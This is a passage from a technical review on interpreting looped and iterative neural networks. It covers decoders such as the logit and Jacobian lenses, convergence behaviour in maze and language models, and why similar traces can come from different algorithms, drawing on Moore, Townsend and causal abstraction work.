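Belrose and colleagues tested whether their lens relies on the same information as the network. They found the directions in the hidden state that most affected the lens's output, then removed them. Removing these directions tended to have an unusually large effect on the network's own output too. The lens is therefore less likely to depend mainly on irrelevant details, but the test doesn't show when the network first uses the information.

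Wang and Reid's decoder, the Jacobian lens, measures how small changes in an early state affect a chosen later state, averages this effect over 1,000 passages of text, and uses the average to translate the early state into the later format. Because the lens is computed from these averages rather than trained to make predictions, it can't learn a shortcut from "Eiffel Tower" to "Paris" unless the network itself has such a connection on average.

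The lens has other limits. In Huginn, it could read a state only about two iterations ahead. When Wang and Reid translated states to the ends of iterations 4, 8, 12 and 16, concepts seemed to accumulate as the model ran. When they translated each state to the end of the nearest iteration instead, the number of readable concepts stayed roughly level across most of the run. The apparent build-up had come from the uneven distances between the states and their targets. The lens also can't detect information that isn't affecting the next word, so it can't distinguish a fact stored for later from one that is absent.

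### Rewarding a good guess at every stage

A person adding 47 and 38 by the usual written method starts with 7 + 8 = 15. Deep supervision would penalize a network for outputting 15 at that step and reward it for a rough guess at the total.

Ouro, a family of looped language models, is trained this way. Its 2.6-billion-weight version runs all 48 of its layers four times, and the loss includes the prediction after every pass. When Wang and Reid gave it this sum, the readout showed "eighty" after the second pass, but the answer settled only in the fourth. A network could produce this sequence by working out the tens first or by estimating the total.

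Ouro's hidden states are easiest to read at the end of each pass, where the training loss was applied. On the conversational prompts, the logit lens picked the model's actual next token 64 to 71% of the time there, but only 1 to 7% of the time in the middle of a pass. In Huginn, the figure was 15 to 25% for most of the run. Huginn's training loss was applied to only one output per run, but the number of iterations before that output varied, so the output layers were trained on states from many depths. An early state can therefore be readable after either kind of training.

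Early readouts often resemble weaker versions of the final answer. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*, compared readouts in four families of looped language models. On average over seven benchmarks, the readout after the first iteration was 4.0 to 23.7 percentage points less accurate than the final one, and accuracy rose with further iterations. One family was an ordinary model whose middle layers other researchers had looped without retraining, so grading early outputs during training can't be the only reason they look like rough guesses.

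Even when an early readout reflects the state correctly, later iterations may also not build on the result it shows. Wang and Reid tested this in Ouro with questions whose answer depends on an unstated concept, such as Italy in "the currency used in the country shaped like a boot". They replaced the concept in the hidden state with another and checked whether the answer changed to match. It did in 38% of cases when they replaced the concept in the second, third and fourth passes, but in only 21% when they replaced it in the second alone.

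When the second-pass replacement failed, the new answer typically reached seventh place in the readout after that pass, then fell to 44th by the last pass, while the original answer returned to first place. The network had worked out the original concept again from the question during the later passes.

### A steady answer from a changing state

Output layers can give the same answer for many different hidden states. Suppose a state consists of two numbers, the output layers use only the first, and the block keeps the first unchanged but reverses the sign of the second. Starting at (5, 1), the state then alternates between (5, 1) and (5, −1). The answer never changes, but the state moves a distance of 2 at every iteration.

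Knutson and colleagues found this behavior in DT-Net, the maze network that closely imitates dead-end filling. They ran DT-Net and PI-Net, which uses a solver to look for a fixed point, on 100 loop-free mazes of each size and examined the hidden states from iterations 3,001 to 3,400. To classify each run, they treated its states as points and counted the clusters and loops the points formed. One cluster without a loop indicates a fixed point, and two clusters without loops indicate that the state alternates between two points.

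| Maze size | DT-Net, fixed point | DT-Net, two alternating points | DT-Net, other patterns | PI-Net, fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 | 15 | 79 | 6 | 100 |
| 19×19 | 0 | 88 | 12 | 100 |
| 29×29 | 0 | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| 39×39 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 49×49 | 0 | 98 | 2 | 100 |
| 59×59 | 0 | 98 | 2 | 100 |

Most of the other patterns involved loops. In some runs, the state alternated between two loops and moved a little further around them each time.

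DT-Net solved every maze of this kind when it ran for 3,000 iterations, although its state hardly ever reached a fixed point. PI-Net reached a fixed point on every maze, including all the 69×69 mazes tested, but still made mistakes on large ones. The researchers found no correlation between the state's long-run behavior and whether the answer was right.

Programs often stop an iterative network once its state changes by less than a set amount, but this rule would almost never stop DT-Net. A rule based on the readout would stop it, but could do so too early. In the chess trace, for example, the readout stayed blank for 14 iterations while the hidden state was changing. A settled readout therefore shows when the answer appeared, but not when the computation ended. A settled state also doesn't show how the network reached it, as Zhang and colleagues proved for several measures taken after convergence.

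Looped language models can show a different kind of cycle, within each iteration. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) followed four models for 128 iterations. In three of them, including Huginn, the state at the end of the block soon became almost the same from one iteration to the next. If the block receives the same state every time, each layer repeats its own output. Each layer then has its own fixed point, and the state goes through the same cycle of states in every iteration.

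A trace taken after every layer would keep zigzagging in such a model, even though nothing changes from one iteration to the next. The rankings that Lu and colleagues plotted for Huginn zigzag this way, repeating every four layers. Seeing progress requires comparing readouts from the same layer in successive iterations.

The fourth model, Ouro, did not reach a fixed point, and its attention patterns drifted once it ran for more than the four passes used in training. Huginn's states rarely failed to reach a fixed point. Without a system prompt, about 0.02% of tokens had states that kept circling or drifting, although Blayney and colleagues warn that this figure depends on thresholds they set by eye.

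A network's state can also stay steady because the network keeps recomputing the same answer. In Huginn, which receives the encoded input again at every iteration, Wang and Reid could read the answer to an easy question from the second or third iteration until the sixteenth. The model kept recomputing the answer from this input rather than storing it. When they cut off the input from iteration 8 onwards, the answer's typical rank fell from 11 to 2,749 within one iteration and then to about 40,000, which is no better than chance. When they replaced the input with a different question at iteration 12, the model still switched to the new question's answer.

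### Testing the decoder

Researchers can check whether a readable quantity comes from the trained network or from the probe by running the same probe on an untrained network with the same design. For example, a probe powerful enough to add up bits by itself could find running sums in the unprocessed input, and this test would reveal that. Sesodia and colleagues ran the test for their ring walks, and the probes' accuracy on the untrained network was within 0.8 percentage points of chance at every layer.

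They also trained probes on shuffled labels, which pair each hidden state with the answer to some other question. A probe can succeed at this only by memorizing examples or exploiting flaws in the test. These probes were never more than 19% accurate, where chance is about 6%. In later tests, the researchers also put all questions about the same ring in either the training set or the test set, so that a probe was never tested on a ring it had trained on.

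Trained lenses need a similar check. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) applies the logit lens and the tuned lens to looped models. It confirms that the tuned lens matches the logit lens when its translators change nothing, and that decoding at full depth reproduces the model's own output. Any difference between the two lenses then comes from what the translators learned.

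Comparing two decoders helps most when they are likely to fail in different ways. Wang and Reid measured how quickly Ouro reaches its answer in three ways: with the Jacobian lens, with the model's own output layers, and with a component that Ouro's designers trained to decide when to stop, which doesn't decode the answer. By all three measures, the model had mostly finished by the third pass. By contrast, Blayney and colleagues found that probes for the right answer to multiple-choice questions did best in the middle of the block, while the logit lens did best near its end. Either decoder alone would have been misleading about where the relevant information appears.

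None of these checks shows that the network uses what the decoder finds. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes recovered properties that networks did not need for their task. Liang and colleagues paired their logit-lens readings with activation patching for this reason.

Patching needs its own controls. When Wang and Reid removed the direction for a concept the question depended on, Ouro kept 71% of its correct answers. When they removed the direction for an unrelated word, it kept all of them, so the effect was specific to the concept.

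The size of the intervention also matters, because a network may be using a concept even if removing that concept's direction doesn't change its answers. Removing a single concept's direction only in Ouro's second pass left all 42 correct answers unchanged, but removing the ten directions that best described the state in that pass left only 6 of them correct. The later passes could restore one missing concept but not ten missing directions. The same caution applies to the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, where removing one probe's direction at a time hardly affected performance.

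## Can different algorithms leave the same trace?

Even if every readout faithfully reports part of the hidden state, concluding that the network runs a particular algorithm, A, takes a further argument:

1. The trace resembles the steps of A.
2. A network that did not run A would be unlikely to produce such a trace.
3. So the network probably runs A.

Researchers can check the resemblance directly by comparing the readouts with the steps of a program. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which is much harder to check because it covers every other method the network might have learned, including ones nobody has thought of.

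Suppose a researcher is about to examine a network that computes running sums and is considering three methods it might use. The first is the sequential loop. The second is the local rule described earlier, in which every position keeps adding its own bit to its left-hand neighbour's value. The third settles all the bits together at the end. When the researcher runs the network, its trace advances steadily from left to right.

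| Method | Probability before | Chance of such a trace | Probability after | After, if nobody had thought of the local rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 50% | 0.9 | 65% | 97% |
| Local rule | 25% | 0.9 | 33% | – |
| All bits together | 25% | 0.05 | 2% | 3% |

The trace nearly rules out the method that settles all bits together, but the loop is still twice as likely as the local rule. With the same evidence, a researcher who had never thought of the local rule would be 97% confident in the loop.

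The competing explanations also include some that aren't algorithms, such as the short reach of the filters in the 2021 running-sum network or a training loss that rewards early guesses.

### Machines that look the same from outside

Moore (1956), in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines*, studied this problem for machines with a finite number of internal states. An experimenter can feed in symbols and read the output, which depends on the current state, but can't look inside the machine.

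Two machines that compute running sums modulo two show how different algorithms can leave the same trace. One has two states, "even" and "odd", and outputs 1 when its state is odd. The other counts ones modulo four, so it has states 0, 1, 2 and 3, and it outputs 1 in states 1 and 3. On the input 1 1 0 1, the first machine goes through odd, even, even, odd and the second through 1, 2, 2, 3. Both output 1 0 0 1. Their outputs match on every input, although only the second machine tracks the count modulo four.

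Moore also proved that for any finite experiment on a machine, there are other machines that would have given the same results but would behave differently in some further experiment. Limiting the number of states removes this problem in principle. If two machines have at most n states each and behave differently, some input of 2n − 1 symbols will reveal the difference. For neural networks, this limit doesn't help in practice. The hidden state of the 2021 running-sum network holds 40 × 120 = 4,800 numbers for a 40-bit string, and even if each number could take only two values, there would be 2^4800 states.

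The maze network DT-Net is a real example. It behaved like a correct maze algorithm when only maze size varied, but not when Knutson and colleagues also varied other properties of the mazes.

*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that if one algorithm computes a function, indefinitely many do, and outputs can't be evidence for one over another because they all give the same outputs. Many of these rivals are silly, such as an algorithm that adds one and subtracts it again at every step, and a researcher can reasonably give them little weight. But the loop, the scan and the local rule are all serious candidates for running sums. The argument is also only about outputs, but a trace includes information about timing.

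### What timing can and cannot settle

Pylyshyn's book *Computation and Cognition* (1984) calls a computer model and a mind weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm to do so. Timing is one kind of evidence for strong equivalence. Pylyshyn's *What is Cognitive Science?* gives the example of a calculator that takes longer to find the logarithm of a large number than of a small one, adds large and small numbers equally fast, and is especially quick with the logarithm of 1. Explaining these times requires describing the calculator's method, including whether it has stored some answers in advance. Two calculators with identical outputs could differ in their timing, method, and stored answers.

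Zhang and colleagues measure the iteration at which each of a looped transformer's answers settles, which is timing evidence of this sort. Psychologists have long known that such evidence can mislead. In 1966, Sternberg asked people whether an item belonged to a short list they had just memorised. Their response times rose almost linearly with the list's length, and Sternberg concluded that people check the list one item at a time.

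Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, explains why the straight line doesn't establish this. The line is evidence against parallel search with unlimited capacity, in which the average time for one comparison stays the same however many run at once, but not against parallel search with limited capacity, in which simultaneous comparisons slow each other down.

A parallel process can closely imitate a serial one. Suppose a comparison running alone takes an exponentially distributed time that averages 40 milliseconds. In the serial model, each comparison starts when the previous one ends. In the shared-capacity model, all comparisons start together and divide a fixed total speed. Each runs at 1/n of full speed while n are under way, and the rest speed up whenever one finishes. The first therefore still finishes after 40 milliseconds on average, the next 40 milliseconds later,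 and so on, as in the serial model. In the unlimited model, the average time until all n are finished is 40 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) milliseconds.

| Items | Serial | Parallel, shared capacity | Parallel, unlimited capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 ms | 40 ms | 40 ms |
| 2 | 80 ms | 80 ms | 60 ms |
| 3 | 120 ms | 120 ms | 73 ms |
| 4 | 160 ms | 160 ms | 83 ms |
| 5 | 200 ms | 200 ms | 91 ms |

The serial and shared-capacity models produce the same distribution of total times, not just the same average, so collecting more response times of this kind would never distinguish them.

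Townsend points out that response times that stay flat as items are added can strongly indicate parallel processing, while times that rise linearly mainly indicate limited capacity. The same caution applies to an iterative network whose convergence time grows in proportion to string length. Each iteration completes a limited amount of the answer, but the local rule would produce the same linear growth while updating every position at every iteration. Zhang and colleagues treat the iteration at which a readout settles only as an upper limit on when the underlying computation finished, and they restrict their claims about mechanism to models in which they also damaged the hidden state.

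Better experiments can separate the serial and parallel models. In one that Townsend describes, a person sees five items either all together for 200 milliseconds or one after another for 200 milliseconds each. A serial process can spend only about 40 milliseconds on each item when they appear together, but 200 when they appear one at a time, so it should be much less accurate when they appear together. A parallel process with enough capacity has 200 milliseconds for every item in both conditions, so it should be equally accurate in both.

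Townsend and colleagues also reversed the design by showing each item alone for only 40 milliseconds. In this version, a serial process has 40 milliseconds per item whether the items appear together or separately, while a parallel process does worse with the brief separate displays. Experiments of both kinds favoured parallel processing. In the original design, a drop in accuracy when the items appeared together would have been weaker evidence for serial processing, because five parallel comparisons that share a limited capacity would also become less accurate.

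Another of Townsend's methods applies more directly to networks. Interrupting a strictly serial process leaves at most one item half finished, whereas interrupting a parallel process can leave many. An experimenter can stop an iterative network after any iteration and probe the positions ahead of the frontier. If the network runs the loop, those positions should hold no partial results. After two rounds of a parallel scan, position 8 should hold the sum of bits 5 to 8, and after two steps of the local rule it should hold the sum of bits 7 and 8. These predictions differ even though all three methods settle the string from left to right.

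*Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models* (Townsend, Yang and Burns, 2011), published two decades after Townsend's article, still described serial and parallel models as "shockingly hard to tell apart" by experiment. It separates whether processing is serial or parallel from three other questions that researchers often confuse with it: when the process stops, how much capacity it has, and whether the processing of one item affects another. The last question matters especially for running sums, because each sum depends on the one before it, which can make the answers settle in order even when the processing isn't serial.

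### Two ways to add on a clock face

The problem also occurs in trained networks. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues examined small networks that had learned to add modulo 59, which means giving the remainder when the sum is divided by 59. The networks place the numbers around circles, like hours on a clock face. The number a sits at the angle θ_a = 2πka/59, where k is a whole number that differs between circles.

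One method, which they call the Clock, adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates:

cos(θ_a + θ_b) = cos θ_a cos θ_b − sin θ_a sin θ_b

together with the matching formula for the sine. The result is the position of the sum on the circle. The other method, the Pizza, takes the midpoint between the two numbers:

midpoint = cos((θ_a − θ_b)/2) × (cos((θ_a + θ_b)/2), sin((θ_a + θ_b)/2))

The midpoint lies in the direction of half the sum, or directly opposite, and doubling its angle gives the sum. The midpoint's distance from the centre depends on how far apart the two numbers are.

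On an ordinary 12-hour face, 2 + 4, 1 + 5 and 0 + 6 all make 6. The midpoints of the first two pairs both lie towards 3, at 0.87 of the way from the centre to the rim for 2 and 4, and 0.5 of the way for 1 and 5. The midpoint of 0 and 6 is the centre, which has no direction. The Pizza therefore gives a weaker answer for 1 + 5 than for 2 + 4 and no answer for 0 + 6, while the Clock gives an equally clear answer for all three pairs. Networks that use the Pizza compensate with several circles, because two numbers nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

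Clock and Pizza networks both add correctly, so their answers alone wouldn't distinguish them. Their scores for the possible answers do, because the right answer's lead over the others depends on the difference between the two input numbers in Pizza networks but not in Clock networks. Design changes, such as how freely the network could use attention, affected which method it learned.

The number of algorithms in this example depends on the level of description. McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the apparently different solutions are versions of one more abstract algorithm, which combines approximate information from several circles to single out the answer. That abstract description may be enough to explain why the network needs several circles, but explaining how it combines its two inputs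 still requires the distinction between multiplying and averaging.

The Clock and the Pizza were found in different networks. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether a single network has only one explanation. They trained networks on logical functions of a few bits, keeping them small enough to list and test every candidate explanation. Several parts of one network could each reproduce its behavior, and one part could have several interpretations. When they started from candidate algorithms instead, more than one algorithm matched the same network under the usual causal tests, and one algorithm could match it in several places.

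More than one explanation of the same network can pass the tests researchers commonly use, though not every explanation will. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network, and that anyone who does want uniqueness will need stricter tests.

### Four grades of agreement

"The network runs algorithm A" can mean several things, and the evidence needed depends on which of them a researcher has in mind. It helps to distinguish four grades of agreement:

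- **Same outputs.** The network and the algorithm give the same final answers, including the same wrong answers where the algorithm makes mistakes.
- **Same intermediate results.** The quantities that the algorithm computes along the way can be decoded from the network, in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
- **Same response to interventions.** Changing an intermediate result in the network has the same consequences as changing it in the algorithm.
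- **An account of the weights.** Someone can point to the weights that carry out each operation and show that together they produce the algorithm's steps.

A trace is mainly evidence about intermediate results, and it can be weaker evidence when a readout shows only provisional answers, as in the Sudoku networks. Knutson and colleagues note that many hidden states decode to the same answer, and that training does not favor any one of them unless the network's designers add a constraint.

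Interventions can distinguish methods that intermediate results alone cannot. For example, an experimenter could return to the string 1 0 0 1 0 1 0 1, whose running sums are 1 1 1 0 0 1 1 0, and flip the value at position 3 as soon as it settles. The loop, the scan and the local rule all settle that position early and then finish the string from left to right, but the flip has different effects on them.

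| Method | Moment of the flip | Wrong positions once the method has finished |
|---|---|---|
| Loop | after step 3 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| Parallel scan | after round 2 | 3 and 7 |
| Local rule | after step 3 | none |

The loop uses the damaged value as its running sum, so every later answer is wrong. In the last round of the scan, only position 7 adds the value from position 3. Under the local rule, position 3 is correct again at the next step, while the error moves one place to the right per step and passes the end of the string at step 9, one step after the rule would normally have finished.

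Zhang and colleagues found that most of the looped transformers they tested kept such damage and one repaired it, so networks with similar traces differed at this grade. Interventions show only how a network responds to the changes someone has tried. An account of the weights can in principle also explain what the network will do with states that no experiment has produced. The Sokoban network comes closest to having such an account among the networks described so far, though researchers have explained only part of its weights.

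### Training a network on an algorithm's steps

Training can make a network's intermediate results match an algorithm's by rewarding matches. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Badia and colleagues, 2022) uses 30 algorithms from a standard textbook by Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein (CLRS), including methods for sorting, searching and finding shortest paths.

Each example contains a problem, its solution, and "hints", which record the algorithm's intermediate results after every step. For a shortest-path algorithm, the hints might give each node's best known distance from the start and the previous node on that route. The network runs iteratively on a graph. At each iteration, every node collects messages from other nodes and updates its hidden state, and the network predicts the next set of hints. The loss includes errors in both the predicted hints and the final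 answer. Training problems have up to 16 nodes, and the main test uses 64.

Because such a network is trained to match the algorithm's trace, a match shows only that one iteration can correspond to one step of the algorithm when the designers impose that correspondence. It doesn't show that the network would learn the correspondence without being trained to, or that it computes each hint the way the textbook algorithm does. The maze networks that learned to reproduce search strategies, for example, still performed much worse on mazes with a different layout.

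Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, removed the hints and trained networks on the final answers. They also made some changes to the network and added a training objective that needed no record of the algorithm's steps. The resulting networks were competitive with those trained on hints and did much better on sorting. Zhang and colleagues cite this work for the finding that networks trained without hints drift towards parallel strategies.

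Sorting shows why a network might do so. Insertion sort, a textbook method, takes one item at a time and moves it past larger items until it reaches its place. For 16 items, it can need 120 comparisons, one after another. But a network in which every node receives messages from every other node can make all 120 comparisons at once. If the list is 7, 2, 9, 4, each node can count how many of the other numbers are smaller than its own. The counts are 2, 0, 3 and 1, which are the numbers' positions in the sorted list, starting from 0. Hints from insertion sort would force the network through a long series of steps in which most nodes do no useful work.

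Engelmayer, Georgiev and Veličković (2023) made this argument in *Parallel Algorithms Align with Neural Execution*. They compared sequential and parallel algorithms for searching, sorting and finding strongly connected components (groups of nodes that can all reach one another). Networks taught the parallel versions took much less time to train and were more accurate.

In *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024), Rodionov and Prokhorenkova instead made the match with the textbook algorithm exact. They restricted each node to a small set of predefined states and trained the network on the algorithm's transitions between them. The networks got perfect test scores, and because there were so few possible states, the researchers could prove that the learned algorithms were correct on inputs of any size. But this design also prevents the networks from finding another method, so the results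 don't show what an unrestricted iterative network learns.

### Swapping the intermediate results

Causal abstraction is a formal way to test whether a network responds to interventions as an algorithm does. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduced it for neural networks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. A researcher proposes a map between the algorithm's variables and parts of the network's hidden state. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing any of those parts has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding variable.

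For the sequential loop, the variable might be the third running sum, which is 1 for the string 1 0 0 1 0 1 0 1 and 0 for a donor string that begins 1 1 0. The researcher runs the network on both strings, replaces the part of the first run's hidden state that supposedly holds the third sum with the same part from the donor run, and lets the first run finish. If the network runs the loop and the map is right, the answers at positions 4 to 8 should change from 0 0 1 1 0 to 1 1 0 0 1, because the loop adds the original later bits to the donor's sum. The share of swaps that produce the predicted result, over many pairs of strings, is called the interchange-intervention accuracy.

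Finding the map is the difficult part, because a network may spread one variable over hundreds of numbers and mix it with others. Researchers therefore often train the map. They usually allow only linear maps, such as a rotation that lines the variable up with a few coordinates, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without such a limit, and under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm. It also maps language models with random weights to an algorithm for a simple grammatical task with 100% interchange-intervention accuracy, even though these untrained models couldn't do the task.

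Suppose different inputs always lead to different hidden states. A sufficiently powerful map can then recover the whole input from the state and run the algorithm on it. When the experiment changes a variable, the map can compute the algorithm's new answer, find a hidden state that happens to make the network give that answer, and swap it in. Every swap succeeds because the map runs the algorithm, whether or not the network does.

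A linear map can't do much computation, but it will miss a variable that the network encodes nonlinearly. A more flexible map can find such a variable, but it might also find one that isn't there. As a precaution, researchers can report how much a more complex map improves the match's accuracy. They can also fit the same kind of map to an untrained network, as Sesodia and colleagues did with their probes.

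The objection is weaker against experiments that don't use a trained map. Zhang and colleagues replaced the complete hidden state at a position, so no trained component could have carried out the algorithm for the network. But such swaps are less specific, because they show which position the later answers depend on but not which variable the state at that position contains.

### When an approximate description is good enough

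None of the networks described so far has been shown to match a textbook algorithm at all four grades on every input. An approximate description can still be useful if it predicts what the network will do on inputs nobody has tried, especially where it will fail.

Describing looped transformers as having a frontier that moves at constant speed does this well. In the S₅ networks of Zhang and colleagues, which were trained on strings of up to 32 elements, the frontier advanced one position per iteration. If this description were complete, a network stopped after T iterations on n elements would get about T/n of the positions right, plus a few correct by chance. The table compares this prediction with the measured share of correct positions.

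| Iterations | 32 elements, predicted | 32 elements, measured | 64 elements, predicted | 64 elements, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 24 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 32 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 48 | – | – | 0.75 | 0.64 |

The prediction is accurate to within 0.03 up to 32 iterations, even on strings twice as long as those in training. At 48 iterations, more than the longest training strings required, the networks do worse than predicted. The description also doesn't explain why some networks get worse after finishing. On 32-element strings, S₄ networks trained with few iterations got 97% of positions right after 16 iterations but only 78% after 48.

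We can predict how many iterations a string needs without knowing whether the network stores its results, like the loop, or keeps recomputing them, like the local rule, because both methods take the same number. The methods do differ in what happens after an error in the hidden state.

Dead-end filling is a similarly useful description of DT-Net, but within a narrower range. It predicts the network's mistakes on mazes with loops, but not its failures on mazes that start at a junction.

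Townsend rejected a related defence of loose descriptions in psychology, that processing may as well be called serial if an experiment can't distinguish it from parallel processing. Townsend argued that people soon accept an uncontested convention as fact, so "as if serial" becomes "serial", and that researchers should test the distinction if it affects how they interpret their data. Townsend also warned that even a well-designed test gives only a local answer, because small changes in the circumstances often change the result. For a network, the circumstances include the sizes, layouts and numbers of iterations tested, so an approximate description is safest when it states the range it covers, as in "DT-Net fills in dead ends in mazes whose start is a dead end".
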